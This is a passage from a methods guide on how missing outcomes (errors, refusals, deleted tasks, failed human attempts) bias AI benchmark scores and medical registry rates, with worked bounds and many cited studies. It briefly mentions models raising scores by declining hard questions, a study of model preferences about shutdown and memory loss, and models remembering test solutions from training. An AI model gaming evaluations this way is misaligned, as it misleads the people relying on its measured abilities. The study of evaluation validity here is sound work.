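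Suppose the third sample had hit an error earlier, while the model was still working on it. An evaluator can turn on the `score_on_error` setting to make Inspect grade whatever the model had done by then. If that unfinished work is wrong, the sample counts in the denominator, so accuracy drops to 1/3 and the failure rate rises from 50% to 67%, even though the model did nothing differently. The fourth sample stays out of the denominator either way.

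UK AISI offers the setting because a crash is a meaningful outcome in some evaluations, such as when an agent breaks its own environment. Anthropic's results suggest that this is often true of dead containers, which Inspect otherwise treats as malfunctions. Refusals stay in the denominator by default, but the optional `fail_on_refusal` setting turns them into errors, which then drop out like any others.

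Halting at the first error keeps failed samples from being dropped from the denominator, but it is impractical for long agent runs, so evaluators often set a tolerance for errors instead. With a tolerance of 10%, Inspect completes a run in which up to a tenth of the samples have failed and reports the accuracy on the rest with a warning. An evaluator can also close a crashed run by recording the hung samples as errors, and the log's status can then be "success".

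The counts that Inspect prints next to the accuracy can understate the losses. In the four-sample example, it reports two scored samples and one unscored. It leaves out the sample with the error, which appears only in its own record. When the model attempts each sample several times, Inspect averages the attempts before counting, so a sample with one correct attempt and one unreadable verdict averages to 1.0 and counts as fully scored. If this happened to every sample in a test, half of all verdicts would be missing and the unscored count would be zero.

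### Counting non-answers as wrong

Inspect leaves many of these choices to the evaluator, and evaluators disagree. The strictest convention counts any case without a correct answer as a failure. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention in testing 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing examinations for health professions. It counts refusals, unreadable answers, provider errors and results missing from the files as wrong.

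Evaluators who count unanswered questions as wrong argue that this gives every model the same denominator, so no score rests on an easier selection of questions, and that it prevents a model from raising its score by declining the questions it finds difficult. They add that a licensing examination tests whether the candidate gives the correct answer, and a candidate who leaves a question blank has not done so.

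This argument is persuasive for refusals and garbled answers, but much less so for a provider's timeout, which is not something a candidate does. Li and Huang also count unusable answers as wrong, and their results show how much the rate of such answers can depend on the provider. They called the models through several services. On one, 278 of 3,263 answers (8.52%) were empty or unreadable, compared with none of 4,984 on DeepSeek's official service.

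The route may not fully explain the unusable answers. The bad route carried mostly chart questions, on which models reason at greater length, and the DeepSeek route carried only DeepSeek's models. The model also seems to matter. GLM-5.3 made more calls over the bad route than Kimi-K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, yet it had only 6 unusable answers in the whole test, compared with their 124 and 149. Li and Huang reasonably conclude that the pattern suggests a connection fault but does not prove one.

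The choice of convention decides which of these three models comes first:

| Model | Unusable answers, of 2,492 | Accuracy, counting them as wrong | Accuracy, dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 124 | 75.56% | 79.52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 6 | 75.08% | 75.26% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 149 | 74.84% | 79.60% |

Li and Huang keep the first ranking as their main result because the second covers only the answers that came through. But if the connection was at fault, the first ranking penalises Kimi and Qwen for a problem that another route might have avoided. GLM is level with them in one ranking and more than four points behind in the other, so the data do not show whether it is as good as they are.

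Foster and colleagues also score missing answers as zero, and they too found that this rule can reverse a ranking. They tested the Reasoning and Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. On the reworded questions, Reasoning failed to produce a readable answer 757 times out of 2,131 (35.5%), while Instruct had no failures. With failures scored as zero, Reasoning scored 19.3% and Instruct scored 27.9%. On only the questions where Reasoning gave a readable answer, it scored 29.8% and Instruct scored 28.3%.

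Reasoning failed on every version of 23 questions. The questions themselves were not the main problem, since the published averages imply that Instruct scored about 24% on them, only slightly below its usual level. Foster and colleagues had also run the original questions with a different sampling setting, and Reasoning answered all of them. Human graders gave it 29.7% on that run and Instruct 34.9%. The wording and the graders differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Reasoning's narrow lead came partly from leaving out answers that would have been poor.

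Another way to treat every model alike is to keep only the questions that all of them answered. Foster and colleagues tried this on the original run, where 41 answers were blank. No score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same. However, the method discards more answers as models are added, because one model's blank removes every other model's answer to that question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost a point this way, although it had left nothing blank.

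In other tests, declining to answer is arguably the best reply. Xun and colleagues asked models 2,579 illustrated examination questions twice, the second time without the images, to find out how much the images help. Without them, models from the GPT-5 family declined to answer a small fraction of the questions and explained that the figure was missing. Xun and colleagues made the models guess in a follow-up test and concluded that the refusals reflected real uncertainty, but the main results still count them as wrong. This scoring makes images look more useful to a model that declines than to one that guesses, because guesses are sometimes right by luck.

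### Leaving non-answers out, or reporting them separately

An evaluation cannot count a non-answer as wrong if its questions have no right answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measures cultural values by giving 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options, for example one that favours personal autonomy and one that favours obedience. A model's score is the share of its answers on one side. *GYROval* excludes refusals and unreadable answers, because counting them for either side would attribute to the model a preference it never expressed.

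They also run the whole analysis a second way, replacing each missing answer with the most common answer to that scenario. This is a useful check on the exclusion rule, but it assumes that the model would have given the most common answer. If a model tends not to answer scenarios where it would have given the less common answer, both analyses will be wrong, and their results may well be similar.

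Only 1.79% of answers are missing in English, 2.07% in Russian and 2.53% in English at a different sampling setting, but the missing answers are clustered. Three models from the Russian company Yandex each gave no usable answer to 11 of the 225 English scenarios in any of 30 attempts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did the same on 5. The other 16 models gave at least one usable answer to every scenario. Nearly 5% of the English scenarios therefore have no usable answers from each Yandex model, and more attempts at the same setting would probably not produce any.

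*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) uses five question formats to ask eight models about their preferences on matters such as being shut down or losing their memory. It classifies every reply before scoring any, because it treats a refusal as evidence about the question format rather than as missing data to discard.

A single score would have hidden that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions, while no other model refused more than 1.3%. The share of usable replies also varied with the question's format. It was 71.9% when questions asked models to name a rate at which they would trade one outcome for another, and 92.3% when questions asked them to respond to costs graded in words. Hung infers that a model's refusal rate in one format does little to predict how it will behave in another.

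The losses from length limits were even more concentrated. Hermes, a model from Nous Research, hit the token limit on 32.4% of its replies, and no other model did so on more than 0.8%. In the pilot, cut-off replies had often gone off task before they reached the limit, so a higher limit might not have made all of them usable.

Even when refusals are reported separately, the preferences that the models declined to state are still missing. Hung's main analysis required a score for every combination of model, format and topic, so it left out three of the eight models, including Claude and Hermes. Its conclusions about how much preferences depend on question format therefore apply only to the five models that answered almost everything.

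Hung calls the answers "not missing at random" because the missing answers come from a few models. As with *SlopBench*, though, uneven losses can still be missing at random if each model's missing answers resemble its recorded ones. Claude's refusals may not meet that condition, since a model may be most likely to decline when its answer would be unusual, but the uneven counts cannot show this.

### Refusals can flatter or condemn

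Dropping refusals always shrinks the denominator. If a model refuses a share r of all prompts, and none of the refusals counts as the event of interest, then

rate among answered prompts = rate among all prompts / (1 − r)

Dropping refusals makes a model look more capable when the evaluation counts correct answers and more dangerous when it counts harmful ones. If a model refuses 100 of 1,000 examination questions and answers 720 correctly, its accuracy is 72% over all questions and 80% over those it answered. If it refuses 900 of 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions and gives harmful help with 20, its rate of harmful answers is 2% over all requests and 20% over those it answered.

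This is because a refusal usually counts as a failure in the first test and a success in the second. Both harm rates are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 2% is how often a malicious user will get help, while the 20% is how often the model's answers are harmful when it does answer.

Comparing groups of people adds a difficulty, because a refusal can itself be the harm. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined audits that discard a model's refusals before looking for bias in its replies. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, asking, for example, whether to rent them a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

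They then measured bias with seven automatic tools, including four AI models acting as judges. Two of the judges flagged nearly every reply as biased, so they could not distinguish the groups. With refusals dropped, the other two flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 and 4.96 times as often as replies about Americans. With refusals included, the ratios fell to 2.03 and 3.78. These estimates are rough; the 95% interval for the 4.96 ratio is 2.35 to 16.17. The judges rated most refusals as polite and unbiased, so counting those refusals made the group that was refused more often look better treated.

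The model refused one group twice as often as the other, but neither denominator shows this. A tool that checks one reply at a time couldn't detect it either, because the unfairness is the difference between two refusal rates. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend publishing, for each group, how often the model refused and how often its answers were biased when it did answer.

### What readers need to rebuild the denominator

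Since reasonable evaluators choose different rules, a published rate is useful to others only if they can recalculate it under their own. For each model, that takes:

- the number of cases the evaluator set out to run, before any deletions from the benchmark;
- the numbers of graded successes and graded failures;
- the number of cases without a graded answer, split by cause (provider error, dead container, time or token limit, refusal, empty or unreadable answer, unreadable grader output);
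- for each cause, whether the published rate counts those cases as failures, counts them as successes or leaves them out.

Li and Huang report that Qwen3.8-Max got 74.84% of 2,492 questions right and gave 149 unusable answers, all counted as wrong. It therefore had 1,865 right answers, and its accuracy without the unusable ones is 1,865 / 2,343, or 79.60%. A reader can also work out the worst-case bounds from these counts, but could do none of this if the paper reported only an accuracy of 79.6%.

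When a model attempts each case several times, the counts should refer to single attempts before averaging, and the report should also give the number of cases with no usable attempt. Didenko and colleagues report both, so readers can see that a 1.79% loss includes 11 scenarios that three models never answered. If the evaluation compares groups of people, languages or question types, each group needs its own counts. Li and Huang would add the access route, the token limit, the dates of the run and the rule for retrying failed calls.

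Refusals do not come labelled, so the evaluator needs a rule for recognising them, and the accuracy of the count depends on that rule. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't". In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, their search at first found 71 refusals, with North Koreans refused 1.15 times as often as Americans. They then noticed that Llama sometimes used curly apostrophes, while their search matched only straight ones. After they corrected this, the search found 91 refusals and the ratio was 1.76.

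## How cases are removed before the test

A log records what happened to every case in a run, but the people who built the benchmark have often discarded some candidate cases before any run. They may have dropped a programming task because it crashed whenever they tried it, a forecasting question because its answer was not yet known, or a sentence because the people labelling it disagreed. These cases never enter the dataset, so no log can show them as missing.

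The bias is still m·(p1 − p0), where m is now the share of candidate cases that the builders dropped and p0 is the failure rate those cases would have had. But someone reading the finished benchmark often knows neither m nor p0, and may not know that the builders dropped any cases.

### Invalid cases and inconvenient ones

Some cases should be removed. If a task's tests reject every correct answer, a failure on it is no evidence about the model. Deleting such tasks changes the result from the failure rate on all tasks to the failure rate on solvable tasks, and most readers probably wanted the rate on solvable tasks. This does little harm if the builders say what they removed and why.

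Other cases are valid but hard to score. A model may refuse the task, or the true answer may not be known for ten years. These cases are part of what the evaluation is meant to measure, so a sample without them is no longer representative. Their outcomes are missing in the same sense as those of a patient who never returns a questionnaire.

A useful check on a removal rule is whether the builders could have applied it before anyone attempted the case. They could have applied "drop tasks that need a graphics card", but not "drop tasks that nobody managed to finish". *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of AI agents' success on longer and shorter tasks, lists the second kind of rule, outcome-based task filtering, as one of five things that can bias its estimates.

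### Repairing or deleting broken tasks

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark that Anthropic used in its memory-limit experiment, have tried both repairing and deleting tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of version 2.0 that used automated checks and an AI model as judge. The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%).

Terminal-Bench (2026) sorts the defects into three kinds. Nine tasks relied on outside software or files that had changed since the benchmark came out. Eight had resource budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different system.

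The team repaired all 28 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12.1 percentage points, and the largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. If that whole gain came from the repaired tasks, its success rate on them rose by about 38 points (12.1 × 89 / 28). Several tasks were unsolved in version 2.0, but none are in version 2.1.

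The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 19 agents, this is consistent with a typical agent moving one or two places. The defects therefore greatly affected estimates of how often agents fail at terminal work, but had little effect on the choice between a strong agent and a weak one.

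Deleting the 28 tasks would have been less work, but it gives the same score as repair only if the repaired tasks are as hard as the others. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the 61 sound tasks and 20% of the 28 defective ones, and would solve 45% of the defective ones after repair. Its score is 47% on the broken benchmark, 55% after repair and 60% after deletion. Deletion gives too high a score because the defective tasks are harder than the sound ones even after repair. This may well be common, since a task with more software to install and longer instructions has more that can go wrong.

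Repair is also imperfect because it tends to follow complaints. Many of the fixes in version 2.1 began as user reports, and work by Z.AI, the company that develops the GLM models, contributed to 11 of them. Developers have more reason to investigate a task their model failed than one it passed when it should not have. Tests that are too strict are therefore more likely to be fixed than tests that are too lenient, so the repaired scores could be somewhat too high.

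Version 4.0 repaired another 19 tasks and deleted eight. The Terminal-Bench team gives four reasons for the deletions, with two tasks under each:

| Reason for deletion | Was the task still a valid test? |
|---|---|
| Unresolved quality or platform problems | Probably not |
| Solutions publicly available | Doubtful, since an agent may pass by recalling or finding the solution |
| "Saturated" (every model in the latest generation solved it five times out of five) | Yes |
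| Refusals | Yes, for anyone who counts a refusal as an outcome |

Deleting saturated tasks, which every model solves, lowers scores a little. If a model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and two of those 60 are saturated, deleting them lowers its score from 60% to 58 out of 98, or 59.2%. The latest models all lose the same two successes, so their order stays the same. But if the team prunes saturated tasks at every release, an unchanged model's score will gradually fall, and it won't measure the share of ordinary terminal work that the model can do.

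The two tasks deleted for refusals are the clearest example here of dropping a case because of its outcome. If such a task stays in the benchmark, the log shows any refusal and readers can decide how to count it. Deleting the task hides the difference between a model that would have refused it and one that would have done the work. Only two tasks are involved, and the team publishes its deletions and treats any change to the task set as a reason to rerun every agent, so readers can at least see that the target quantity has changed.

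### An audit that starts from the failures

SWE-bench is a test of whether models can fix real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests decide whether its change works. The original set had many defects, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, three engineers to each, and kept a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. (Some evaluators then skip a few more problems because these will not run on their machines.)

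The engineers screened for unclear problem descriptions, among other faults. Removing unclear problems is reasonable when the tests accept only one of several possible readings. It also changes what is being estimated, because real bug reports are often unclear, and the failure rate on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of how a model performs on unclear ones.

Three reviewers per problem missed some defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of the 500 problems and found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not share. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions,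 so many valid solutions fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other faults that the same original fix had dealt with. The remaining seven had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are defective. Those 82 are 59% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, but that rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a problem with impossible tests is certain to be in that group. OpenAI did not examine the other 362 problems. Their tests evidently accept o3's solutions, so they can be passed, but they might also accept wrong solutions, and an audit of failures alone cannot find that defect.

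This selection matters if someone deletes the defective problems and recalculates the scores. A model that fails 100 of the 500 problems has a failure rate of 20%. If it failed all 82 defective problems, deleting them leaves 18 failures among 418 problems, or 4.3%. If it passed 31 of the 82, deleting them leaves 49 failures, or 11.7%. Two models with the same original score would then differ by more than seven percentage points.

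OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Passing a defective problem can therefore be a sign that the model saw the solution in training. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores instead of repairing or pruning the benchmark, and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, which it found to be less affected.

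### Forecasting questions that can resolve only one way

The outcome of a forecasting question can determine whether it gets into the dataset. The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take years. Researchers therefore often use "backtesting", in which they select past questions whose answers are now known and give them to a model as if the answers were still unknown.

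*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" This question can resolve to yes as soon as a war starts, but it cannot resolve to no until 2036. If it appears in a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, and a model can work that out without knowing anything about Sudan.

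Suppose people ask 100 questions of this type. The event will happen in 30 cases, and in five of those it happens before the researchers collect their data. The dataset then contains only those five questions, all with the answer yes. In the terms used earlier, a is 5 in 30 and b is zero. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the dataset contains no questions with the answer no to give more weight to.

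The selection can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. One forecaster gives every question a 30% chance, which is right on average, and another gives every question 100%.

| | Brier score on the 5 questions in the dataset | Brier score on all 100 questions |
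|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Always forecasts 100% | 0 | 0.70 |

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing datasets. In one that Halawi and colleagues built from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way. In another, which Tao and colleagues built from questions that had resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial to answer for the same reason. Shares this small would not make a poor forecaster look excellent, but they could easily change which of two closely matched forecasters scores higher.

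The bias can also favour questions that resolve as no. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The question had resolved by 2025, and the answer had to be no because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Including both types of question does not remove the problem, since a model can use the fact that it is being backtested to deduce the answer to each.

Cases also go missing when researchers write their questions afterwards from news reports. News covers what happened much more than what did not, so many questions that would have been sensible at the time never get written. If a company closes early in 2025, for example, hardly anyone will later write a question about its revenue that autumn. Paleka and colleagues found that questions written from news often contain shortcuts, and that even weak classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no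 questions in one such dataset.

Their remedy for backtesting is to admit a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the evaluation. The Sudan question could not be used until 2036, whatever happens there. This rule excludes more questions, but it selects them by deadline, which is known in advance, rather than by outcome. It also narrows the target quantity, since the test then covers only questions with fairly short deadlines.

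### Items on which annotators disagree

Many benchmarks get their answer keys from several annotators who label the same items. If the annotators disagree about an item, its correct answer is in doubt, and the builders may leave it out. This usually makes models look more accurate, because items that people disagree about tend to be difficult for models too.

In a hypothetical test, five annotators judge whether each of 1,000 online comments is insulting. They all agree on 800 comments and split three to two on the other 200. A model matches the annotators on 95% of the agreed comments and matches the majority on 60% of the split ones. Its failure rate is 12% over all 1,000 comments, but 5% if the test's builders drop the split ones.

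Which figure is better depends on why the annotators disagreed. Some comments can be taken either way. They have no single right answer, so removing them is like removing a broken task, and the 5% is an accurate failure rate for clear-cut comments. Other comments have a right answer but are hard, as when two of the five annotators miss the sarcasm in a plainly insulting comment. Removing these hides the failures that a user would most want to know about. Both kinds of comment can produce a three-to-two vote, so to tell them apart, someone has to review a sample of the split items, ideally with more expertise or time than the original annotators had, much as registries trace a sample of their missing patients.

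Keeping every split item and marking it by majority vote penalizes a model for disagreeing with the majority as often as a human annotator does. When five annotators split three to two, one picked at random agrees with the majority only 60% of the time. The model in the example also agreed 60% of the time, but majority marking counts the other 40% of its answers as failures.

Dropping split items can also hide differences between models. If a second model matches the majority on 95% of the agreed comments and 80% of the split ones, it fails 8% of the time overall, compared with 12% for the first. Without the split comments, both fail 5% of the time. Dataset builders can avoid most of this problem by keeping split items, labeling them as split, and reporting their failure rate separately.

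### Human attempts that ended in failure

In some evaluations, people's outcomes are missing, and this affects the AI's score indirectly. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, using the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It first estimates each task's length, defined as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

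To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals to attempt them and records their times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which leaves out the failed ones. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones, so METR left out nearly half of the human attempts at the longer tasks.

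In a note from January 2026, METR explains that it leaves failed attempts out of its estimates of task length because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. It accepts that the estimates would be longer if it treated a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours.

That alternative is a standard method in medicine, where it is called survival analysis. A patient who leaves a study alive after three years did not survive for exactly three years, but for at least three. In the same way, a programmer who gives up after five hours shows that the task would have taken that person more than five. If f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, and S(c) is the probability of still being unfinished at time c, the analyst chooses the task length that makes this product as large as possible:

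f(t) for each success × S(c) for each failure

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, after two and three hours, and two give up, after five and eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.4 hours. If completion times follow a lognormal distribution with the spread between people that METR has estimated for its own testers, the method above gives 5.2 hours. If the two who failed had each given up after half an hour, it would give 2.5 hours, almost the same as ignoring them. Late failures therefore raise the estimate much more than early ones.

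Failed attempts are sometimes shorter than successful ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive environments, recorded 2,893 attempts by members of the public. Unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones. METR's tasks and testers are very different, so this shows only that we can't assume failures come late.

Survival analysis assumes that when a person gives up is unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. This seems doubtful here. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, testers could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and had incentives to do so. In most cases they also had to stop after about eight hours. People who are stuck probably need more time than people who are still making progress, so even the corrected lengths could be too short. On the other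 hand, METR's worry about irrelevant failures would apply to a tester who lost three hours to a faulty computer, because those hours give no information about the task.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes the AI models look less capable. The effect on the published horizons is moderate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

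The rate of progress is much less sensitive. In the same reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. If the correction multiplied every task's length by the same factor, it would multiply every horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The real correction cannot be quite that uniform, because people failed much more often on the long tasks. ErnestScribbler also names a possible bias that cannot be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time could change.

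Other errors bias the horizons in the opposite direction. METR thinks its human times probably overstate what an expert would need on the job, because the testers lack a regular employee's background. In a March 2026 note, METR adds that the measured lengths are noisy, so the longest are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for that noise might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then about 12 hours, by 25–40%, although METR stresses how uncertain the estimate is. Nobody has yet combined these corrections with the one for failed attempts, and the net error could be in either direction.

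METR keeps the tasks that no tester completed, because deleting them would have removed many of the hardest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that valid human times were unavailable for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, and that METR used an expert's estimate for these. This is better than deleting the tasks, but the estimates are hard to check. According to METR's March note, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, but this figure comes from tasks that a tester did complete. It applies to the remaining tasks only if experts estimate their length just as accurately.

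All of these figures concern the task suite that METR used until mid-2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports newer METR results and gives a separate account of how difficulty was estimated, so the 28–47% should not be applied to those results.

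## Bounds that assume nothing about the missing cases

An evaluator who knows how many outcomes are missing, and nothing else about them, can still put limits on the failure rate. The failure rate among the missing cases, p0, cannot be below 0% or above 100%. Substituting those two values into p = (1 − m)·p1 + m·p0 gives the *worst-case bounds*:

lowest possible rate = (1 − m)·p1

highest possible rate = (1 − m)·p1 + m

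The lower bound on the failure rate counts every missing case as a success, and the upper bound counts them all as failures. The registry described earlier has 1,000 patients, 80 recorded failures and 200 missing outcomes. Its complete-case failure rate is 10%, but its true rate could be anything from 8% (80 in 1,000) to 28% (280 in 1,000).

The distance between the bounds is always m, however large the registry. The complete-case rate, p1, lies a fraction p1 of the way up from the lower bound, so a rate of 10% is a tenth of the way up. When failures are uncommon, the true rate can therefore be much further above the reported rate than below it.

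The economist Charles Manski made this argument in 1989 about surveys that some people do not answer, as Dominitz and Manski (2024) recount in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that nobody can narrow them without adding an assumption or new information. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) prove this for both ratings and yes-or-no outcomes in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*. If a share m of the ratings on a scale from 1 to M is missing, the bounds on the average rating are (M − 1)·m apart. On a five-point scale with a fifth of the ratings missing, that gap is 0.8 points.

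An outcome with no upper limit, such as the cost of treatment, has no highest possible average, so analysts have to choose a bad value for the missing cases. *Sedation, temperature and pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation*, the plan for a trial of care after cardiac arrest, sets this value at two standard deviations from the group's average, which is a severe test but not a true worst case.

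A third of NORspine patients did not reply, so the failure rate, reported as 24.1%, could be anywhere from about 16% to 49%. That range is too wide to tell a good operation from a poor one. Bounds can still be useful when the question is narrower. *Bridging the Gap Between Treatment and Accountability* (Sabisa, Faye and colleagues, 2026) calculated them for tuberculosis treatment registers at two rural South African health facilities, where staff had marked more and more outcomes "not evaluated". Among patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis in 2024, 38.5% had a recorded success and 30.8% had no evaluated outcome, so the success rate was between 38.5% and 69.3%.

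The recorded success rate was 80.9% in 2021, and Sabisa and colleagues suspect that incomplete reporting explains part of the 42-point fall by 2024. Even if every unevaluated patient in 2024 had been treated successfully, the rate would still be almost 12 points lower than in 2021. Incomplete reporting in 2024 can therefore explain at most 31 of the 42 points. With so few patients, the rest could well be due to chance.

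### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far describe only the patients in the registry. If those patients are a sample from a larger group, such as everyone who will have the operation, both bounds have sampling error. The lower bound is the share of patients who are recorded failures, and the upper bound is the share who are either recorded failures or missing. Each is an ordinary proportion with an ordinary standard error:

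standard error of a bound B = √[B(1 − B)/n]

For the registry of 1,000 patients, the lower bound is 8% plus or minus 1.7 points and the upper bound is 28% plus or minus 2.8 points. Widening the range by those margins gives 6.3% to 30.8%. With 10,000 patients, the widened range would be 7.5% to 28.9%. The larger registry removes most of the sampling error but none of the 20 points that come from missing outcomes.

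Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, credit Joel Horowitz and Manski with the first intervals of this kind, which are meant to cover the entire range between the true bounds. They propose a narrower interval that is meant to cover only the true rate. When the bounds are far apart, the true rate can be near only one of them, so only an error at that end can make the interval miss it. Extending each end by 1.64 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, is then enough for 95% confidence. For the registry of 1,000, this gives 6.6% to 30.3%, which is hardly different from the wider interval.

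Dominitz and Manski prefer a single estimate with a single margin. Their estimate is the midpoint of the bounds, which keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be. If n1 people responded, their "total margin of error" is

½·√[(1 − m)²/n1 + m²]

The first term under the root is sampling error, which shrinks as more people respond, and the second is nonresponse, which does not. The paper's example is a US election poll from July 2024, for which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part. The published margin of error was 2.8 points. The formula gives 49 points, because about 98.6% of the people called did not take part.

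Election polls rarely miss by close to 49 points, so pollsters evidently know something about the people who do not answer. The 49-point margin is correct only for someone who knows nothing about them. The midpoint of the bounds also leaves out such knowledge. For the registry it is 18%, which assumes that the treatment failed in half of the missing patients. Few doctors would believe that of a treatment that fails in 10% of the patients they see again.

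### Tasks left out of SWE-bench Verified

AI evaluations often lose a much smaller share of their cases, which makes the bounds tight enough to be informative. For its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It leaves out the 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, typically because their tests need network access or software versions conflict.

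Epoch AI puts the largest possible effect on a score at 3.2 percentage points, since 16 of the 500 tasks are missing. The effect would be that large only if a model solved all of the other 484 tasks and none of the 16. For most models the limit is lower. By the bias formula, if a model solves 60% of the 484 tasks, including the missing 16 would lower its score by at most 1.9 points or raise it by at most 1.3.

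Epoch AI expects the actual effect to be far smaller, because models on the benchmark developers' own leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 omitted tasks at least once each. This shows only that most of the omitted tasks are solvable. GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score is better evidence, since it is 59.9% with the 16 tasks and would be 59.8% without them.

OpenAI left out more tasks when it announced GPT-5. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the model's score is 74.9%, but this covers only 477 tasks. The other 23 had solutions that did not reliably pass on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could have applied that rule before GPT-5 attempted anything, and it lists all 23 tasks by name, so there is no sign that it chose them to flatter the model. The score over all 500 tasks is still unknown:

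lowest success rate = 0.954 × 74.9% = 71.5%

highest success rate = 71.5% + 4.6% = 76.1%

The reported failure rate of 25.1% could be anywhere from 23.9% to 28.5% on all 500 tasks. That range is narrow enough to show that GPT-5 beat its predecessor o3, which scored 69.1% in the same announcement. Even if o3 had solved all 23 omitted tasks and GPT-5 none, o3 would have scored 70.5% on the full 500, though that is only a point below GPT-5's 71.5%.

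Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.5% for its new model in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), and noted that this covered all 500 tasks while OpenAI's scores covered 477. GPT-5's range includes 74.5%, so either model could have scored higher on the full set.

### Comparing two treatments or two models

Suppose group A has the higher recorded failure rate and group B the lower. To find out whether the missing cases could reverse that order, count them in the way that most favours A: all of A's as successes and all of B's as failures. A is certain to have the higher failure rate only if

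(1 − mA)·pA > (1 − mB)·pB + mB

where pA and pB are the recorded rates. The possible values of the difference span mA + mB, so comparisons are less certain than single rates. If both groups have the same share missing, the condition becomes pA − pB > m/(1 − m). With 5% missing from each, a gap of more than 5.3 points is safe. With 20% missing, the gap has to exceed 25 points. For two models that Epoch AI has run on its 484 tasks, any lead of more than 3.3 points would survive whatever happened on the other 16.

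Bardakçı and Arslanparçası (2026) compared two forms of a dental cement in *Powder–Liquid Versus Premixed Putty MTA from the Same Manufacturer for Full Pulpotomy*. In a full pulpotomy, the dentist removes the inflamed tissue from the crown of a tooth and covers what remains with the cement. The researchers invited 82 children back for a check-up about a year later, and 60 completed it.

| | Powder mixed with liquid | Ready-mixed putty |
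|---|---|---|
| Children treated | 47 | 35 |
| Outcomes missing | 17 | 5 |
| Success among those checked | 90.0% (27 of 30) | 93.3% (28 of 30) |
| Success if all the missing failed | 57.4% | 80.0% |
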